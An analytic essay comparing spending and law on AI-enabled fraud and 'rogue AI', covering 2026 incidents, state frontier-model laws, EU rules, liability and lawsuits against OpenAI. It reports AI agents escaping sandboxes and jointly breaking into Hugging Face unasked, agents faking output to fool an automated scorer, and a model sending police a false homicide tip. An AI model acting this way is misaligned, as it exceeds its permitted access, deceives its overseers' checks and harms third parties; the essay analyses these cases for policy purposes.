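We can't make a similar comparison for the United States, because its anti-fraud funding is spread across many agencies and no single strategy gives a total. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had a budget of about $425 million in 2024. But the FTC also handles mergers and monopolies, so that figure greatly overstates what it spends on fraud. The FBI investigates fraud too, along with terrorism, espionage and much else.

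American losses are better documented than spending. Straight Arrow reports that people told the FTC they had lost about $16 billion to scams and fraud in 2025. That figure can't be added to the $20.9 billion reported to the FBI, because some victims will have complained to both agencies.

Going by the available figures, the US provides much less public money for testing AI than Britain does. In 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the following year. Even AISI's original £60 million is several times that. The gap in capacity may be smaller than the gap in funding, since CAISI can draw on staff elsewhere in government. Like AISI, CAISI works on both misuse and the behaviour of the models themselves.

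The United States has more private money than Britain for research on rogue AI. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, planned in early 2025 to give about $40 million for technical AI safety research over five months. Most of the largest AI developers are also American, so total American spending on rogue AI may well exceed Britain's, even though the American public institute is smaller.

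### What developers moved after the 2026 incidents

The break-in at Hugging Face led developers to give up some training time. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused training to prepare its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After an agent escaped its sandbox again on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

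Anthropic had discovered break-ins by its own models, and said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These are simulated settings in which a model learns by trial and error.

Developers also reassigned about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If each engineer cost £400,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, their work would cost £60 million a year, as much as AISI's original budget. But not all of their work would reduce the risk from rogue AI. Security engineers also stop outsiders from stealing models, and privacy engineers protect customers' data from ordinary mistakes.

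The cost of the pauses is harder to estimate. A developer loses time against its competitors, but it can use some of the idle computers for other work, and it still pays its staff. Most of the benefit of a pause is lost if the company restarts with the same weaknesses, as OpenAI did when it resumed its hacking tests in early July. It would be more useful to measure what the staff built during the pause, such as better sandboxes or alarms that stop an agent automatically.

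These changes were responses to rogue behaviour and were of little use to fraud teams. They also show how quickly a company can move resources after an embarrassing incident. By comparison, the British fraud strategy allows until 2029 for INTERPOL's global task force to be fully established. A company can act faster partly because it can stop its own training alone, while a case against a scam compound needs several governments to cooperate.

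### Is either risk neglected?

The case that fraud gets too few resources is fairly strong in Britain. The Home Office puts its economic and social cost at no less than £14.4 billion a year in England and Wales, so the strategy spends about 58 pence for every £100 of harm. Including ordinary police and bank spending would raise that figure considerably, but outcomes suggest the justice system still lacks capacity. The national crime survey estimated more than 4 million frauds against individuals in the year to September 2025, and courts sentenced 3,631 people for fraud. A gap is expected, because one offender can defraud thousands of victims and many offenders live abroad. But fraud prosecutions have fallen by 56% since 2015, and a fraud case takes an average of 626 days to reach a charge, compared with 80 for crime in general.

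Investigators need help with digital evidence, and courts need time to hear the cases. More money for AI research would not fix these problems. If ministers cut AISI's budget and gave the money to the police, they would add a relatively small sum to a much larger system and lose some research on criminal misuse.

Most spending on rogue AI is meant to prevent something much worse than the limited damage known so far, so comparing the spending with that damage is a poor way to judge whether the risk is neglected. The comparison makes rogue AI look well funded, since Britain alone has promised £40 million for a unit to deal with rogue agents.

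Compared with possible future harm, the answer depends on how much one thinks a catastrophe would cost. Take the Forecasting Research Institute panel's lower estimate, a yearly chance of about 0.02%, and suppose that the world spends $500 million a year on preventing loss of control. (That sum is invented, since nobody has a reliable total.)

| Assumed cost of a catastrophe | Expected yearly harm | Spending per $100 of expected harm |
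|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $2 billion | $25 |
| $800 trillion | $160 billion | About 31 cents |

Relative to the size of the risk, prevention of rogue AI gets about 40 times as much money as the British fraud strategy if the lower cost is used, and about half as much if the higher cost is used. The panel's estimate also includes catastrophes that people cause deliberately, so the table understates the relative funding for preventing rogue AI. The comparison also leaves out most police and bank spending against fraud.

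Staff numbers are a better reason to call rogue AI neglected. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety worldwide, around 600 of them in technical research, and not all of those worked on loss of control. Britain's police forces, banks and fraud agencies together almost certainly employ far more people to deal with fraud. Because the AI safety field is so small, ten more alignment researchers may matter more than ten more fraud investigators. That advantage shrinks if the field grows faster than experienced people can train newcomers, or if developers won't let outside researchers study their most capable models.

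## What do laws require for each risk?

Different laws are meant to cover the two risks. New laws on the most capable AI models deal with catastrophes, including loss of control, but their threshold for harm is so high that they barely apply to the rogue AI cases known so far. After the Hugging Face break-in, American officials relied mainly on older laws about nuisance and unfair business practices. Fraud falls under criminal, consumer, payments and telecoms law, most of which applies whether or not the criminal used AI.

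### The state laws on frontier models

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so three states have passed their own. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025, followed by New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They apply to "frontier" models, which developers train with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of the duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

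All three define catastrophic risk in the same way. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California law in a database of AI legislation, gives the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
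- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition therefore covers some misuse as well as loss of control. It also covers some fraud, because the thefts it lists include "theft by false pretense", which means getting someone's property by lying to them. The fraud counts only if the AI commits it unsupervised and takes more than $1 billion in one incident.

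The laws mostly require developers to publish and report information. A large developer has to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It also has to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents".

| | California | New York | Illinois |
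|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $1m | $3m | $3m |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

New York's figures come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the law's starting date comes from *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The Illinois law was signed on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish the report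 but may black out trade secrets.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a developer just over the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for OpenAI.

### A deepfake fraud and a thousand scams

The $25 million deepfake fraud against Arup would have had to be 40 times as large to reach the threshold in these laws. People also planned and ran the fraud, so it wasn't a theft without human oversight, and the video software was probably not a frontier model. Even a $2 billion fraud would fall outside the theft clause if a gang supervised the AI closely, though it could fall within the clause if the gang started an agent and left it to steal the money alone.

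The thousand small scams fall short for similar reasons. If each victim lost $2,000, the total would be $2 million, and it would take more than 500,000 such victims to pass $1 billion. The losses would also have to count as a single incident, a term the laws don't define. Even if all of the $893 million that Americans reported losing in AI-related complaints in 2025 counted as one incident, it would be too little.

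A developer could comply with all three laws while criminals used its model for thousands of scams. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because the three laws are meant to prevent catastrophes and other laws already forbid fraud.

### Why the break-in may not have been reportable

The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case, because an AI system carried out a cyberattack that nobody had asked for. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the California governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

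Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the state could reach that view. Most kinds of critical safety incident require actual injury, death or catastrophic damage, and the break-in caused none of these. The only other kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think the break-in may meet some of these conditions but doubt that it meets all. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest to establish.

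They wrote in July, before outside researchers found that some agents had faked output. That finding strengthens the case for deception, but the agents were apparently trying to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether a scorer counts as monitoring. One could also argue that the attack did reveal a greater catastrophic risk, since hundreds of agents worked together on an unsupervised cyberattack, which is one of the dangers the law lists. The state's reading is reasonable, but others are possible.

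Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It required reports for more kinds of incidents than SB 53, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request, but only if the incident "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that too. The bill's requirement for outside audits might have helped more, because an auditor could have examined the sandbox before July.

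A duty to report would not have made OpenAI announce the break-in much sooner, because it told the public within about two days of discovering its own part in the attack, faster than even the 72-hour deadline. The duty would have been more useful for the warnings in May and June, if the law had covered them. A deadline that starts with discovery also does little to speed up reporting when a developer takes months to look through its logs, as happened with the cryptocurrency wallet.

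Another gap in the reporting rules is that they don't require a developer to tell the organisation its agent has broken into. The developer only has to tell the state, or an appropriate authority if lives are in danger. State officials can pass reports on to other parts of government, and the public gets only anonymised summaries. An organisation that hasn't noticed the intrusion could therefore remain unaware of it even if the developer followed the rules.

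Arnold and Llerena would require reports of incidents that are unexpected, reveal dangerous abilities or expose a failure of safeguards, even if no one was hurt. Regulators could get far too many reports this way, so Arnold and Llerena would let companies report most events periodically and in aggregate, with quick reports only for the most severe. That seems sensible, although an aggregate report can hide an early warning like the first note in OpenAI's package store.

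OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Davis Wright Tremaine says the RAISE Act gives New York's financial regulator broad power to make rules, so New York may be able to adjust its rules faster than California. But a regulator usually can't lower a threshold set by statute.

### How the European rules differ

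The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American figure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply. Those who sign its safety chapter have to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Fraud isn't on the list, and although harmful manipulation comes closest, the code describes it mainly as an attempt to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

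The Act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents, with no billion-dollar threshold. These incidents include serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code gives developers five days to first report a serious cybersecurity breach. An event like the Hugging Face break-in is therefore more likely to be reportable in Europe than in California.

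The Act's duties apply to models on the European market, but most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. A regulator would probably have a stronger case over the minority that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, after the attack.

| Case | State laws on frontier models | EU rules for general-purpose models | Other law that could apply |
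|---|---|---|---|
| $25m deepfake fraud | Too small, and people directed it | Probably not reportable | Fraud and impersonation law |
| A thousand $2,000 scams | Too small, even in total | Probably not reportable | Fraud law; refunds in some countries |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Probably not reportable | Possibly reportable | Negligence, nuisance and unfair competition |

### What fraud law adds when the criminal uses AI

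A person who lies to get money commits fraud whether or not a chatbot wrote the lie, so prosecutors did not need a new AI offence to charge the three men accused of impersonating chief executives. Newer rules mostly deal with the methods scammers use and who pays for the loss.

In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under a 1991 law on telephone calls. Callers generally need the recipient's consent before using one, so the authorities can act against a campaign of cloned-voice calls without proving that each call was fraudulent or that anyone lost money. They still have to find the caller, who may be in another country.

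A separate FTC rule, in force since April 2024, forbids impersonating a business or a government body and makes it easier to recover money for victims. A scammer who posed as a company's finance chief would probably break it. As adopted, the rule did not cover impersonating a private individual, so a scam call that used a clone of a grandson's voice would fall outside it, although the call would still be fraud.

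Britain's reimbursement rules help victims even if nobody catches the criminal. Payment firms have to refund up to £85,000 per claim for transfers to another British account, and the sending and receiving firms share the cost. The rules cover only individuals, very small businesses and small charities, so they suit the thousand small scams but wouldn't help a company the size of Arup, even if its payments had gone to British accounts. They also don't cover cryptocurrency payments or international transfers, so the victim of a fake investment site may get nothing back.

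American law protects customers less. Banks generally have to refund a transfer that a thief made without the customer's permission, but not one that the customer made after being deceived. AI assistants make this distinction harder to apply. If an assistant with permission to shop pays a fake shoe store, it's unclear whether the customer authorised that payment, or whether anyone deceived the customer.

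Social media companies have usually paid little for scams on their sites, partly because American law protects platforms from most claims over what users post. Europe is moving towards sharing liability between banks and platforms. Under a deal that EU negotiators reached in November 2025, a platform that leaves up fraudulent content after someone has reported it would have to compensate banks that refund the victims. The deal applies to the site that carries the content, so it wouldn't make OpenAI liable if a scammer used ChatGPT to write a fraudulent advertisement.

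Laws on abusive sexual images go further and sometimes regulate the AI system itself. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. From 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act also bans AI practices involving intimate images made without consent or sexual images of children. This ban targets crime directly and applies even when the harm is not catastrophic.

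General laws can also apply to developers in such cases. In January 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into nonconsensual sexual images that people had made with xAI's model Grok, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

### Who is liable when nobody intended the harm?

A criminal who tells an agent to break into banks still intends the break-ins, even if the agent chooses the banks. Rogue AI is much harder to prosecute. American and British hacking laws generally apply only to a person who gains access intentionally or knowingly, and an AI system isn't a person whom a court can convict. Some of the agents at Hugging Face wrote that the target was outside their authority, but that doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

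The same problem arises outside hacking. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that one of Anthropic's models sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide in October. A person who knowingly sends police a false tip can face charges. If no one at the company knew about the tip, a prosecutor would need another basis for a case.

Civil claims don't always require proof of intent. A victim can usually claim for negligence by showing that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable loss. A company that has already seen its agents escape, as OpenAI had from earlier security alerts, will find it harder to argue that the next escape was unforeseeable. Hugging Face had costs to claim for, such as rebuilding machines. The owner of the test wallet would find it much harder to claim damages, because the tokens had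 no cash value.

Companies can't easily shift the blame to the AI. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had given the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

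It can still be unclear which company should pay. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' commentary on the review by Bengio and colleagues, notes that harm can be hard to trace to a particular design choice and that several companies may share responsibility. Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant that one company built on another's model, and the assistant invents a discount to win a sale. The customer would naturally seek compensation from the shop, which might then try to recover its loss from its supplier. Who pays may depend more on the contract between the shop and the supplier than on any AI law.

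Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud shows how laws written for people can miss harm that an AI causes without anyone intending it. Since September 2025, a large organisation can be guilty if an employee or other associated person commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent it. Hogan Lovells advises companies to cover AI-made documents and fake approvals in those procedures. But if an AI sales agent misleads customers and no employee meant it to, it is doubtful that any "associated person" has committed fraud. The customers might still have a civil claim.

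Europe's new product liability rules make some claims easier. They cover software, including AI, placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective but not that the maker was careless. The rules wouldn't help a business in Hugging Face's position, because companies can't claim under them.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has suggested a simpler rule, that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in security tests that lead to hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. This would cover Hugging Face and the companies Google's agent attacked by mistake. It would not cover the test wallet, because the agent in that case was doing ordinary coding. One advantage of the rule is that the company that controls the test would bear the cost, but it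 could also discourage testing that finds dangers before release.

### Investigations and lawsuits

California has gone furthest in testing these questions. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it in San Francisco on 16 November. The state argues that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which applies to businesses of every kind.

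Bonta rejects the idea of "rogue AI systems run amok" and blames a culture that puts growth before safety. This helps his case, since it is easier to hold a company responsible for a predictable accident than for the actions of an unpredictable machine. Bonta also cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. Those warnings are good evidence that the company knew of the danger, but using them in court could make other developers more reluctant to discuss risks in public.

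OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it does little to answer the allegation that OpenAI ignored its own alarms. The state may have difficulty with the nuisance claim, because a public nuisance has to affect the public more widely, and the known damage fell mainly on one company.

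Other states have joined a coalition that wants answers about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement wrongly states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, which matters because many legal duties begin only when a developer releases a model. Engadget reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October, but that case concerns young users and mental health.

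The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. It is looking for possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to The News International. The FTC has some precedent because it has used its powers against companies that failed to protect customers' data. But Hugging Face was a victim of OpenAI's agents, not a customer who had believed OpenAI's advertising, so the FTC may find it easier to act on misleading safety claims than on the break-in.

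The agency that pursues scammers and impersonators is also investigating rogue AI. This is the clearest overlap between the two bodies of law, and it means the same lawyers and investigators may have to choose between the two kinds of case.

### The White House accord and the states

The White House has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles in which the companies promise "robust internal controls". No regulator can fine a company for breaking the accord, but if a company falsely advertised that it was complying, the FTC could in principle treat that as deception.

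In 2025, Trump also signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the administration can challenge the law in court or ask Congress to override it. Developers therefore have to prepare for the New York and Illinois laws without knowing how long those laws will survive. Unlike Trump, Newsom has supported state regulation. He signed two bills to strengthen safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents.

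Compliance is hard to check even for SB 53, which is already in force. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to Mission Local. Illinois's audits should help with this, but only from 2028.

### How ready other countries are

The World Internet Conference assessed how prepared 24 countries were for the risks of advanced AI, based on public information up to 31 August 2026. It used 22 indicators in six areas, including law, testing and incident reporting. Most countries did relatively well on institutions, such as having a body in charge of AI. They did worse on technical testing, checking that companies comply, and holding someone accountable.

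Under 30% of the countries, at most seven, had stable incident reporting. The share was also under 30% for limiting what AI systems may do once in use, and for governing data, supply chains and open-source models. The conference found particular gaps in emergency response, in learning from incidents, and in sharing information and holding exercises across borders.

These results call for some caution because public documents can make a country look ready even if its officials have never handled an incident. The documents may also omit a confidential reporting channel that works well. The conference warns against reading the assessment as a ranking. The assessment also concerns advanced AI rather than fraud, so a country with excellent payment protection could still score badly.

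Poor information sharing across borders is probably the most serious of these gaps for both risks. In the Medicare case, the developer was in another country, and Australia learned of the intrusion months later. Police who trace a scam to a compound abroad have a similar problem, but they can use agreements that countries made for ordinary crime. When an AI agent acts without anyone directing it to, it may be unclear which authority to contact.
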